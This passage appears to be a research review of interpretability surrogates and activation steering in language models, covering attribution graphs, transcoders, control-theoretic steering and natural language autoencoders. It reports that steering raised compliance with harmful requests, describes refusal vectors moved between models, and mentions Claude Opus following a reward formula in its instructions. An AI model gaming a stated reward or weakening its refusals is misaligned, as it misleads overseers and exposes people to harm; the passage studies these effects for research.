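Even in a successful case, a surrogate can predict the general effect of an intervention but miss the exact output. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 using separate features for the last digit and the approximate size. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, as would happen if it kept the tens digit and took the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

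### Does it matter how a component is removed?

In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) tested whether an estimate made for zeroing a component also works for replacing it with its average or its value from another run. The test used flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system with wiring based on anatomical maps. Flyvis has only 604 classes of connection, so Dhawan could remove each one individually and compare the true effects with estimates from attribution patching.

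If M is the motion signal that the network outputs, w a connection's strength, x the input to the neurons, and r the current that replaces the connection's own, the estimated loss of signal is

w · ∂M/∂w − r · ∂M/∂x

The first term estimates the effect of cutting the connection, and the second estimates the effect of supplying the replacement. When the replacement was an average over other films, estimates using both terms had a Spearman correlation of 0.872 with the true effects. The first term alone, which is the right estimate for zeroing, had a correlation of 0.126.

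The mismatched estimate was still good at finding the important connections. Given one random connection from the true top 20 and another from the rest, it ranked the top-20 connection higher 93% of the time, compared with 97% for the matched estimate. Its own top 20 included about 10 of the true top 20, compared with about 13 for the matched estimate. Changing the type of removal therefore affects the shortlist much less than it affects the predicted effect sizes.

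Dhawan also tested whether effects measured one at a time predict what happens when many connections change together. Dhawan tried to zero as many of the 604 connections as possible while still reproducing the full model's response on at least six of eight film clips. When the connections with the largest true effects were kept, a median of 320 were needed. Those effects were measured in the real network, so the difficulty here is in combining them rather than in estimating each one.

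This is a small vision network, and its numbers may not carry over to language models. But the mismatch comes from a term in the formula that zeroing doesn't need, so there is no obvious reason why language models wouldn't have it too.

### When features switch on and off

Derivatives describe small, smooth changes, but many SAEs are discontinuous. A TopK SAE scores every feature, keeps the k features with the highest positive scores, and sets the other features' coefficients to zero. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied how this affects predictions in Pythia, a family of small open language models. The main test uses a pair of SAEs on neighbouring layers of the 70-million-parameter model, each keeping 16 of its 32,768 features.

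Suppose three features have scores 5, 3 and 2.9, and k = 2, so the coefficients are (5, 3, 0). If an intervention at the previous layer lowers the second score to 2.8, the third feature replaces the second and the coefficients become (5, 0, 2.9). An ordinary attribution graph assumes that the selected features stay the same, so it predicts (5, 2.8, 0). This prediction misses nearly all of the change in the coefficients, even though the graph predicts every score correctly.

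Li calls the distance that a score must move before the selection changes the feature's margin, and proposes a margin graph that selects again after predicting the new scores. With p for the scores, z for the coefficients and Δp for the predicted change in the scores, the two predictions are

ordinary graph: ẑ = z + PΔp

margin graph: ẑ = TopK(p + Δp)

where P sets the change to zero for every feature that the SAE hadn't already selected.

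Such switches are common. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs, zeroing one feature changed the next layer's selection in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left the selection accounted on average for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the coefficients. Reducing a feature by only a tenth changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases.

On the main pair, reselecting features cut the median error in the predicted coefficient change from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. For the one-tenth reduction, both graphs had errors below 0.02. Most of the gain came from reselecting features rather than tracking more of them. A version that tracked every score but used the old cutoff had an error of 0.516 over all three strengths, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph.

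Li then tested whether the better coefficients also predict behaviour. The task was subject–verb agreement, where the model should give the correct verb form a higher logit than the incorrect one. Li wrote each graph's predicted coefficients back into the network, ran the rest of the network, and compared the change in the logit difference with the change the intervention actually caused. Over 4,893 interventions, the ordinary graph had an average error of 0.146. The margin graph, though far better at predicting features, had an average error of 0.285, which is higher than the 0.237 from predicting no change at all.

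The explanation lies in the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. Write the activation as h = Gz + r, where G is the decoder and r is the remainder. The real change is then

Δh = GΔz + Δr

In the example, GΔz removes 3 units of one direction and adds 2.9 units of another. If the two directions are at right angles, the change has length 4.2, even though the activation may have moved by only a few tenths. The remainder r must also jump to cancel most of the excess. Li's patch kept r at its old value, so this cancellation was missing, and it would have been missing even if the coefficients had been predicted perfectly. In the public TopK pairs, the decoded change from entering and leaving features was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the whole change in the activation.

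Keeping the remainder fixed is correct at the layer where someone intervenes, but at a later layer it wrongly predicts that the remainder won't respond. The resulting error is larger when a prediction passes through two layers in turn. When Li converted the predicted coefficients back into an activation halfway, the error at the third layer was 0.884 with the ordinary graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. Applying the derivative to the activations throughout and converting to features only at the end reduced the error to 0.053.

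The behavioural result comes from one task and one very small model, but it shows that a surrogate can predict a network's features better and still be worse at predicting what the network will do. Someone designing an intervention for its effect on behaviour should test that effect directly, which is sometimes also faster. For the 48 interventions that Li timed at one position, rerunning the real layer took 2.93 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for the margin graph. The margin graph also lost its advantage for larger interventions. When Li zeroed all 16 selected features at once, its error was 0.670, compared with 0.631 for the ordinary graph.

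### Planning a rhyme

In the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the ending only when the researchers did it at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. The researchers took these results as evidence that the model plans its rhymes.

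Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the intervention on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six open cross-layer transcoders. Jacopin tested seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, intervening at every position in the prompt and at eight strengths. In all seven, the effect was concentrated at a single position. This was the last token before the rhyming word in six combinations and one token earlier in the other, but never the line break. In a wider set of 444 pairs of prompts and replacement rhymes, 247 showed a detectable effect, and in all of those it peaked at the last token.

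A peak at the last token is weak evidence of planning, because anything that promotes a word works best just before the model outputs it. Random directions also had their largest effect there, though it was much smaller. Only two of the seven combinations changed the output noticeably, raising the probability of the new word to 48% and 85%. In another, the intervention multiplied the probability by almost 34,000, but it started so low that it only reached 0.9%. Swapping one of the added features in that combination had raised the multiple from 3.5 to almost 34,000. The best intervention strength ranged from 1 to 25 across the seven combinations.

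Jacopin next intervened at the line break and let the models write the whole line. In one set of 720 lines, the added word became the first word 703 times, and the rhyme six words later didn't change. The choice of features may partly explain this result. Lindsey and colleagues traced a particular completion back to the features behind it, whereas Jacopin searched for features whose decoder vectors point towards rhyming words. Features found by Jacopin's method tend to make the model output a word immediately, and other features could store a plan.

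In the last test, which used no transcoder, Jacopin took a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme and copied its entire residual stream at the line break, at every layer, into the original run. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change. Since this replaces everything the network stores at that position, the failure is hard to attribute to the surrogate. These small models probably don't store a usable plan for the rhyme at the line break.

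Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition rather than a refutation, which seems right because the models tested are much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* did find rhyme planning in Qwen3 models, and argues that planning appears as models grow. People designing interventions therefore can't assume that a feature-level result on one network will hold for another, even when the same kind of surrogate is available for both.

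### Training the replacement under steering

All of these surrogates learned from unperturbed runs. *STR* (supervised transcoder replacement; Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a transcoder while steering it, then leaves it in the network permanently. This avoids the gap that comes from transferring an intervention back to the original MLP, but the resulting network differs slightly from the original.

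The transcoder replaces one MLP, and the rest of the network stays fixed. During training, a vector u pushes on 256 of the transcoder's features, and the training adjusts u and the transcoder together to minimise

L = L(target, steered) + L(protected, steered) + L(unsteered)

The first term rewards the behaviour that steering should produce. The second penalises changes to the original network's answers on protected prompts while steering is on. The third keeps the network's outputs close to the original's when steering is off. Yu and colleagues then discard u, freeze the transcoder, and fit new steering vectors to it with existing methods.

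In their experiments, the target was a preference for accepting correction, and the protected prompts were harmful requests that the model should refuse. The table gives results for steering vectors optimised for the target alone. Each cell gives, as percentages, the average probability of the target answer followed by the rate at which the model complied with harmful requests from three datasets not used in training.

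| | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unsteered | 77.1 / 11.4 | 76.7 / 17.2 | 73.2 / 10.9 |
| Original, steered | 79.7 / 42.5 | 74.1 / 20.4 | 82.0 / 35.0 |
| Replacement, unsteered | 78.5 / 10.9 | 79.3 / 16.3 | 78.2 / 11.1 |
| Replacement, steered | 79.6 / 14.4 | 84.7 / 15.4 | 84.1 / 12.9 |

Steering the original Gemma models more than tripled their compliance with harmful requests, even though the steering target was unrelated to such requests. The replacement removed most of this side effect. Results were similar for vectors made as in ordinary steering, by subtracting average activations. A third method, which already protects against side effects, gained little from the replacement on Llama. Compliance with harmful requests fell by 0.9 points, within the margin of error, and the target score dropped slightly.

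Some of the improvement may come from weaker steering. On Gemma-3-12B, the replacement raised the target score by 5 points before any steering. Steering then added about 6 points, compared with about 9 in the original network. The smaller Gemma model shows the same pattern, but Llama doesn't. Yu and colleagues matched the nominal steering strength, but features in the Gemma transcoders can't go below zero, so the actual change varies with the input and can be smaller than intended. The main comparisons also don't include a transcoder trained without steering, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from training under steering rather than from the sparse layer or additional training on refusals.

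## How well does steering work when it is computed from a fitted model of the network's response?

Yu and colleagues exposed a transcoder to steering while they trained it. Chalnev and colleagues train their effect model, ŷ = vM + b, only on the measured effects of steering. To measure the effect of a steering vector v, they add it to the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B while the network generates a batch of short texts. They then run the finished texts through the network again up to layer 12, average the activation of each SAE feature, and subtract the average for texts generated without steering. The result, y, lists the changes in 16,384 features.

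The vectors are decoder directions from a larger SAE at the same layer. Some directions disrupt the network much more than others, so Chalnev and colleagues scale each vector until it raises the network's prediction loss by 0.5. To fit the model, they rescale every vector to length 1, then choose M and b to minimise the squared error between ŷ and y.

### Choosing a vector from the map

The predicted effect on feature j is v·M_j + b_j, where M_j is the jth column of M. Among vectors of length 1, the one that points along M_j makes this largest, because a dot product is greatest when the two vectors are parallel. Chalnev and colleagues start from that direction and subtract a correction:

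s = M_j / ‖M_j‖ − λ Mb / ‖Mb‖

They set λ to 1 throughout and rescale s to length 1. Most of the largest entries of b belong to features that are active on a large share of tokens. Mb is the direction that increases the activation of this mix of features, so subtracting it should reduce their activation.

The first term does not account for the effect of M_j on the other 16,383 features. Even so, the formula above did far better than the more obvious approach, which is to specify a rise in feature j and no change in any other feature, then solve for v by least squares using the pseudoinverse of M. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines topic and coherence, the formula averaged 0.36, compared with 0.12 for the pseudoinverse approach.

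Chalnev and colleagues attribute the difference to how they collected the data. A direction that disturbs many features raises the loss quickly, so it gets a low strength and its recorded effects are small. M_j therefore already points away from disruptive directions to some extent. Inverting M probably adds to the problem. If M should stretch some direction by a factor of 0.1 and the fit gives 0.05, the pseudoinverse makes the push in that direction twice as large as it should be, which is one way optimisation can magnify a surrogate's errors. The simpler formula can work with a less accurate surrogate, since M_j only has to point in a useful direction.

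### Does it beat simpler steering vectors?

Chalnev and colleagues tested nine topics, including London, weddings and anger. At each strength, the network completed "I think" 256 times, and the score multiplies the grades for topic and coherence. Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, later repeated the comparison with the published effect models and added a version that targets several features at once. These are the averages over the nine topics:

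| Steering vector | Chalnev, 2B | Chalnev, 9B | Soo, 2B | Soo, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of average activations | 0.217 | 0.253 | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| SAE decoder direction | 0.129 | 0.218 | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| Effect model, one feature | 0.360 | 0.338 | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| Effect model, several features | – | – | 0.470 | 0.398 |

The two sets of results agree closely. The advantage of the effect model's vector was largest for London on the 2B model, where it scored 0.538 and the other two vectors scored below 0.05. The advantage was smaller on the 9B model, where the difference of averages scored highest on four of the nine topics in the original tests.

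Part of the advantage may come from the correction term or from the grader. Steering with the correction alone raised the coherence grade from about 0.64 to 0.72. At a strength of 100, it also put a proper noun into almost every text, and Chalnev and colleagues suspect that the grader may give higher scores to text with proper nouns. The scores don't measure the transfer gap for the 16,384 features, because they depend only on the finished text.

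To choose several features, Soo and colleagues compare SAE activations on texts that do and don't show the desired behaviour. They drop features that are active on more than 1% of tokens, keep those whose activations differ most between the two sets of texts, and pass the whole list through M. They picked the number of features with a parameter sweep, so some of the improvement may come from tuning.

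Soo and colleagues also measured damage to the 2B model's general abilities. With every method, text prediction began to worsen at a strength of about 40, and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell once the strength passed 50. The best strength for the London vector in the original tests was 100. The MMLU tests used vectors for other topics, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the strength with the best topic score may already damage the network's other abilities.

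*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers a reason why measured effects help. It distinguishes features that are more sensitive to the input from features that have more effect on the output. The month feature fits this distinction because its label describes the text that activates it, but the feature made Gemma write the digits of years.

Measuring 50,000 effects is slow, and one has to repeat it for every layer. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, avoids generating text altogether. If p is the share of tokens on which a feature is active and e is its encoder direction, the predicted change for a small push v is

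Δp ≈ β p(1 − p) (e·v)

where β is a constant. The method then picks the v that brings these shares closest to those in example texts of the wanted kind. It assumes that average feature activity stays about the same as the network continues writing.

Morise used this method to make Llama-3.1-8B ask seven kinds of question, such as questions about causes or alternatives. At the best steering strength, more than 90% of the questions were of the right kind for four of the seven, and about 60% to 70% for the other three. Fluency fell as the strength rose. The method beat another SAE-based method on six of the seven kinds, but Morise didn't compare it with the effect model, so it isn't clear whether the effects are worth measuring.

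### Steering as a control problem

These methods all produce a fixed vector, but the controller of Skifstad and colleagues computes the vector it adds, u = (β* − v·z) Kv, from the activation z at each layer. They get the feature direction v by subtracting one average activation from another. The target β* is λ times the distance between those two averages at each layer, so a single number λ sets the steering strength for the whole network.

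The matrix K comes from the linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool of control engineering since 1960. It starts from the linearised layers, with Jacobians A(k), and finds the pushes δu that minimise the combined cost of pushing and of the deviations δz that remain:

δz(T)ᵀ Q_T δz(T) + Σ [ δz(k)ᵀ Q δz(k) + δu(k)ᵀ R δu(k) ]

where T is the last layer. Q and Q_T set the price of missing the target, and R sets the price of pushing hard. The solution works backwards from the last layer, with S(T) = Q_T:

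K(k) = (S(k+1) + R)⁻¹ S(k+1) A(k)

S(k) = Q + A(k)ᵀ S(k+1) (A(k) − K(k))

S(k) gives the lowest total cost achievable from layer k onwards. For example, in one dimension, let A = 0.8 and S = R = 1, so that K = 0.8/2 = 0.4. Without steering, a deviation of 1 would shrink to 0.8 at the next layer. Steering adds a push of −0.4, which reduces the deviation to 0.4. A higher R would make the push smaller.

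Skifstad and colleagues compute the Jacobians once, at the average activations for prompts of the desired kind. They then use the same K for every prompt and token, although the real Jacobians vary.

### Why feedback tolerates a rough surrogate

Suppose the surrogate has A = 0.8, the real layers have A = 1, and K is 0.4 throughout. All the pushes are planned in advance, starting from a deviation of 1. The surrogate predicts deviations of 0.4 and then 0.16, so the planned pushes are −0.4, −0.16 and −0.064. In the real network, these pushes leave deviations of 0.6, 0.44 and 0.376. If the plan continues over more layers, the deviation approaches a third of its original size.

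With feedback, the controller instead subtracts 0.4 times the deviation it observes at each layer. The deviation falls to 0.6, 0.36 and 0.216, and keeps shrinking towards zero. The wrong A slows the correction but no longer leaves a lasting error. However, if the real A were 1.5, each layer would multiply the deviation by 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1, and it would grow despite the pushes.

Skifstad and colleagues compared 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B to check whether one set could be used for many prompts. The similarity was about 0.8 in early and late layers and lower in the middle layers, where it reached about 0.5 when all the prompts concerned the same concept.

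A high similarity score does not guarantee that the fitted model predicts the effect of steering correctly, because the score compares the main directions in which a layer's output changes but not the input changes that cause them. Suppose one Jacobian copies the first input to the first output, and another copies the second input there. Their similarity score is a perfect 1, yet a push on the first input changes the output of only one of them. How well the controller tracks its target in the real network is better evidence.

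### A bound on the tracking error

Skifstad and colleagues prove a limit on how far the activation at layer k can be from its reference value:

‖δz(k)‖ ≤ ‖Φ(k,1)‖ ‖δz(1)‖ + Σ ‖Φ(k,i+1)‖ ( ‖ε(i)‖ + ½ L(i) ‖δz(i)‖² )

Here Φ(k,j) is the product of the matrices A − K from layer j to layer k − 1, and Φ(k,k) is the identity. The first term is what remains of the initial deviation. The sum, over i = 1 to k − 1, adds the errors from each earlier layer after the later layers have shrunk or enlarged them.

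Each layer contributes two errors. The first, ε(i), arises because averaging activations at each layer separately gives a sequence of states that the network wouldn't produce. The second comes from curvature, the part of the layer's response that a Jacobian leaves out. It grows with the square of the deviation, so doubling the deviation can quadruple this error.

The curvature constant L(i) isn't known. Skifstad and colleagues estimate it from sample runs, by comparing the real layer's output with the linear prediction and taking the largest value of

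2 × (prediction error) / (deviation)²

A new prompt could exceed that value, so in practice the bound is an empirical check rather than a guarantee. The bound held at every layer in ten runs on Gemma-2-2B. It became looser with adversarial prompts and when the controller had to move Japanese prompts towards the activations of a code prompt, but the actual tracking error stayed stable.

The theorem also assumes a more capable controller than the one used for steering. The assumed controller applies a push of −Kδz, which responds to the whole deviation, while the steering formula responds only to the part along v. If an activation deviates by d at right angles to v, then v·d = 0 and the push doesn't change. The deviation reaches the next layer as Ad, as if there were no controller, so the factor A − K in the bound doesn't apply to it.

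### What feedback cannot correct

A controller of this kind can bring v·z to its target while the rest of the activation goes wrong. The controller's own pushes can contribute to this, since Kv generally points in a different direction from v.

The same limitation is explicit in *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (Hong, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the method to video models. A single activation in these models can contain almost 88 million numbers, and its Jacobian would fill more than 30 petabytes. Hong and colleagues therefore project activations onto a small subspace, built from pairs of prompts with and without the target feature, and control only that part. They check how much of the feature's direction the subspace captures, which shows whether the projection has lost the feature but does not measure side effects outside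 the subspace.

Reaching the target for v·z also doesn't determine how the network behaves. In one test, Skifstad and colleagues steered towards football and churches together, using the same λ for both. Raising λ from 1 to 2.5 increased the share of texts in which football appeared from 61% to 90%, and the share in which churches appeared from 18% to 62%. The controller gets no feedback about the finished text, so someone has to run the real network to find the λ that gives the wanted behaviour.

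### What linear control achieves

To measure toxicity, Skifstad and colleagues had each network continue 1,000 prompts, five times, and used a classifier to count toxic continuations. They also measured perplexity, or how poorly a separate language model predicts the text. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent writing. To measure truthfulness, they asked questions based on common misconceptions and multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Each cell gives the value without steering, then with it.

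| | Toxic texts (%) | Perplexity | MMLU, toxicity steering | Truthful × informative (%) | MMLU, truthfulness steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 → 0.18 | 8.95 → 12.26 | 54.5 → 53.6 | 48.6 → 67.8 | 51.9 → 48.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 → 0.12 | 6.74 → 8.35 | 66.0 → 67.1 | 46.2 → 63.6 | 64.7 → 65.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 → 0.12 | 8.30 → 9.01 | 79.4 → 78.5 | 53.2 → 76.3 | 78.8 → 71.7 |

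Steering has large intended effects, but some of its side effects are also large. On Gemma-2-2B, steering with the fitted model almost eliminated toxic texts but raised perplexity by more than a third. Mean-AcT, a simpler baseline, left 0.50% of the texts toxic with a perplexity of 8.70, slightly better than the unsteered network's. On Qwen-2.5-3B, perplexity rose from 8.96 to 22.35. Truthfulness steering lowered Qwen-2.5-14B's MMLU score by about seven points, and the 32-billion-parameter version's score fell by about as much. The truthfulness direction came from the multiple-choice version of the benchmark used to test truthfulness, so the gains may be smaller on other kinds of question.

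Skifstad and colleagues also built a PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller, which uses feedback but no Jacobians. It aims for the same targets and responds to the current error, the error's running total and its latest change. Comparing the two controllers shows how much the linear surrogate adds to feedback. For truthfulness, the surrogate added almost nothing on Llama-3-8B (63.6 with it, 63.0 with PID) but a lot on Qwen-2.5-14B (76.3 with it, 61.5 with PID).

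For toxicity, both controllers were run at several strengths on highly toxic prompts. The PID controller did slightly better at mild targets, but its output became incoherent on most models at λ = 2, where the linear controller still worked. Equal values of λ don't reduce toxicity equally, so it is fairer to compare the toxicity and variety of the output directly. On Gemma-2-2B, PID at λ = 1 left 4.5% of texts toxic, and 66% of the word pairs in its output were distinct. The linear controller at λ = 1.5 was worse on both measures, with 6.9% and 63%. On Llama-3-8B, the linear controller at λ = 2.5 had 1.3% toxic texts and 55% distinct pairs, slightly better than PID at λ = 1, with 2.7% and 54%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from feedback itself, with the surrogate helping mainly when the target is far from the network's normal behaviour.

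### Can side effects be forecast?

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict which SAE features would steer with few side effects before steering with any of them. The reasoning again uses a linear approximation. If d is a feature's decoder direction and g_j is the gradient of a later feature j, then adding αd changes feature j by about α g_j·d, so a direction that overlaps with many gradients should disturb many features. Computing all the gradients would take a lot of work, so Duan used simpler statistics, such as how close d is to other decoder directions, which features tend to be active together, and how strongly d directly affects the output logits.

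Duan steered with 300 features in each of four networks and used two measures of how clean the steering was. Stability was how consistently a feature pushed the logits in the same direction across contexts, and collateral change was the number of later features that moved noticeably. On features left out of the fit, the rank correlation between predicted and measured collateral change was 0.56 in GPT-2 small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B. How often or how strongly a feature is active was a worse predictor in all four networks.

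Duan then ranked unused features by predicted cleanliness, tested the top and bottom groups on new text, and divided collateral change by the size of the effect on the logits. In GPT-2 small, the top group was more stable than the bottom group (0.610 against 0.538) and caused less collateral change (3.49 against 4.01). The top group did better only on stability in Pythia and only on collateral change in Llama (0.209 against 0.281). In Gemma, it caused slightly less collateral change (0.433 against 0.450) but was no more stable. The most useful statistic also differed between networks, so a forecasting rule from one network may not work on another.

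These interventions were weak. Duan added each decoder direction at a strength of 1 and only at the last token, while the London vector worked best at a strength of 100 and acted on every token. In GPT-2 small, the top group's advantage in collateral change was already weaker at a strength of 2. The forecasts can help in choosing which features to try, but there is little evidence that they hold at the strengths people use to change a network's output.

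### Collateral damage across steering methods

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers side effects more broadly, comparing 23 methods on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Its evaluation suite, SteerScope, has 15 measures of the intended effect, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, social bias, truthfulness, refusal of harmful requests, transfer to other languages and the amount of training data needed. The paper tests methods with adjustable strength at several settings to show how side effects grow with the intended effect.

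No activation steering method made either model express the target concept more strongly than a well-written prompt did without also causing more side effects overall. For example, A-PSR, which learns both a direction and how strongly to apply it at each token, raised concept expression on the 9B model by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, but scores on eleven side-effect measures, each rescaled to its range, fell by an average of 0.12. This average weights every measure equally, and some steering methods beat prompting on particular abilities. Methods that learned their intervention through training generally balanced concept expression against side effects better than methods that took directions straight from activation statistics or from an SAE.

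Yang and colleagues tested neither the effect model nor the linear controller, but their results expose a gap in the evidence for both, because Chalnev and colleagues and Skifstad and colleagues compared their methods only with other kinds of steering, not with prompting. Morise's method beat prompting on five of the seven kinds of question with Gemma-2-9B, but Morise measured only the questions' kind, fluency and form.

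Some weak interventions improved abilities they weren't meant to affect. Steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed these gains, so they came from the particular direction rather than from small disturbances in general. Yang and colleagues suggest that the target concept is entangled with others in the network. A surrogate that models only the target would miss such changes, even if it predicted the target perfectly.

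Side effects also grew when the prompts changed language. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on English prompts, then tested it in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On Gemma-2-2B, most methods still expressed the target concept about as strongly, but 11 of the 13 methods reduced the relevance of the answers more than in English, and nine reduced fluency more. Steering with a plain difference of averages raised concept expression by 0.31 in both settings, but it lowered fluency, scored from 0 to 2, by 0.26 in English and 0.58 in the other languages. Prompting lowered fluency by less than 0.02 in either setting.

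## Can an intervention be designed on a smaller model or on a written description of activations?

Chalnev and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B with 50,000 vectors to fit one effect model, and doing the same on a much larger network would take far more compute. Finding a steering vector in a small network and translating it to the larger one would take less. Bello and colleagues base this approach on what they call the linear representation transferability hypothesis, under which their affine map, with matrix Q and offset p, exists at some pair of layers for any two models with the same tokenizer and training data.

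Their reasoning starts from a universal state g, a long vector that records every feature of the text so far. Each model keeps a linear projection of it:

h(small) = S g + s

h(large) = L g + l

where S and L are matrices and s and l are constant vectors. Then Q = L S⁺, where the pseudoinverse S⁺ recovers as much of g as the small model's activation allows. Suppose g has three coordinates and the small model keeps two. A fitted Q can only guess the third from its correlation with the others, and an intervention may break that correlation. A behaviour that depends on the third coordinate alone can't be designed in the small model at all.

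The offset p is also questionable. A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so p should cancel:

(Q h₁ + p) − (Q h₂ + p) = Q(h₁ − h₂)

Bello and colleagues nevertheless use Qv + p, which adds the same direction to every vector they transfer.

### Evidence from two Gemma models

Bello and colleagues looked for shared geometry directly by fitting a linear map from the decoder directions of a Gemma-2-9B SAE to those of a Gemma-2-2B SAE. Both SAEs were for layer 20 and had 16,384 features. The error (the square root of the summed squared differences) was about 114. Random matrices gave much larger errors.

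This is weaker evidence than it seems. If every decoder direction has length 1, as is usual, the same measure for the whole 2B dictionary is √16,384 = 128, so the map leaves (114/128)² ≈ 79% of the dictionary unexplained. A regression with 3,584 predictors and 16,384 unrelated rows would leave about 78% unexplained by chance. The fit also pairs the two dictionaries' features by index, although separately trained SAEs list their features in arbitrary order. Random matrices could have larger errors just because their entries are larger.

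The steering tests are more informative. For refusal, Bello and colleagues computed a steering vector by subtracting average activations on harmful requests from those on harmless instructions. Vectors mapped from the 2B and 9B models each changed how harmless the responses were about as much as a vector found in the target model itself. Each point on the curves averages only 15 responses, so the standard error can reach 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the test could miss a moderate difference between the mapped vectors and the target model's own.

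They also steered the 9B model on a range of multiple-choice tasks and measured the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. On most tasks, the results with mapped and native vectors were highly correlated and close in size. But both sets of results come from the same 9B model on the same questions, so they would agree to some extent even if neither vector did much. A stricter test would compare how much each vector changes the logit difference relative to the unsteered model.

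A smaller trial tested ways to make the 9B model write in capitals, mention dogs or continue in French. Mapping the small model's SAE coefficients directly to the large model's activations worked better than mapping the small model's activations, perhaps because the coefficients had already separated out the wanted feature.

Bello and colleagues acknowledge that Oozeer and colleagues, in concurrent work, found mixed or negative results for affine maps and mainly used a nonlinear map. It is also unclear whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion, or how to map between model families that split text into different tokens.

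### From an activation to a description and back

With a natural language autoencoder, a researcher plans a change to an activation by rewriting a sentence that describes it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the autoencoder's two halves in two stages. The first is supervised training on activations paired with summaries, which Claude writes to describe the text up to that activation. Without this stage, the verbaliser V wrote nonsense, because it had never been given an activation in place of a word. After this stage, the autoencoder typically explains 30% to 40% of the variance.

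The next stage trains V and the reconstructor R to reduce reconstruction error. V writes several descriptions of each activation, and R tries to rebuild the activation from each one. Reinforcement learning then makes V more likely to write the descriptions that led to the most accurate reconstructions, while R learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps V close to its earlier writing style. The finished autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations of three Claude models.

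In Claude Opus 4.6, attempts to change the planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked about half the time. Some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering vector might just have promoted that word.

Another experiment avoids this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus for a random odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token and steered at that token. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did, although the edit changed only how the description presented the reward.

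### Steering by editing the description

Both of these edits act only at the token that the description came from. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, combines many such edits into one direction and reuses it on other questions and in other models. The name stands for "verbalize, edit, reconstruct, steer". The aim is to shorten the reasoning that some models write before they answer. They often interrupt it to check their work, with a paragraph that starts with "Wait" or "Hmm", and many of these checks don't change the answer. The method has six steps:

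1. Train a natural language autoencoder on layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model.
2. Take one correct solution to a competition problem and find the 35 paragraph breaks that come just before an expression of doubt.
3. Have V describe the activation at each break. The last paragraph of the description tᵢ predicts the text that comes next.
4. Replace that paragraph with a fixed one, which predicts that the derivation will continue. Call the result tᵢ′.
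5. Compute R(tᵢ′) − R(tᵢ) for each break, scale these differences to length 1, average them, and scale the average to length 1. This gives a single direction, N.
6. While the model reasons about a new question, steer at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens: h ← h + α‖h‖N.

Neither half of the autoencoder runs during the last step. On the 1.7B model, α is 1, so the added vector has the same norm as the activation.

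Vitenko first tested single edits at a quarter of that strength. Without an edit, the model expressed doubt 96.5% of the time when a "Wait" paragraph was about to begin. The edit towards continuing reduced this to 74.2%, while a random vector reduced it only to 94.1%. Before ordinary paragraphs, an edit that predicted doubt raised the rate from 8.8% to 35.1%. So the effects matched the meaning of the edits. At higher strengths, even the control edits suppressed doubt, so this test can't show that meaning still matters at α = 1.

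Over whole solutions, N reduced the number of tokens by 45.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On the harder MATH-500, it reduced tokens by 31.3% and accuracy by 3.05 points. Random vectors of the same length didn't shorten the output. A prompt asking for concise solutions reduced tokens by 34.9% on GSM8K with almost no loss of accuracy.

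The edits to the descriptions didn't always match the effect of steering. Vitenko built another direction from the same 35 breaks by editing each description to predict doubt. Steering along it made the output somewhat longer, but didn't clearly change the number of doubtful paragraphs at any of three strengths. Steering along −N, which no description had suggested, nearly doubled that number at α = 0.25. The edit may have had little to add because the 35 activations already came just before doubt.

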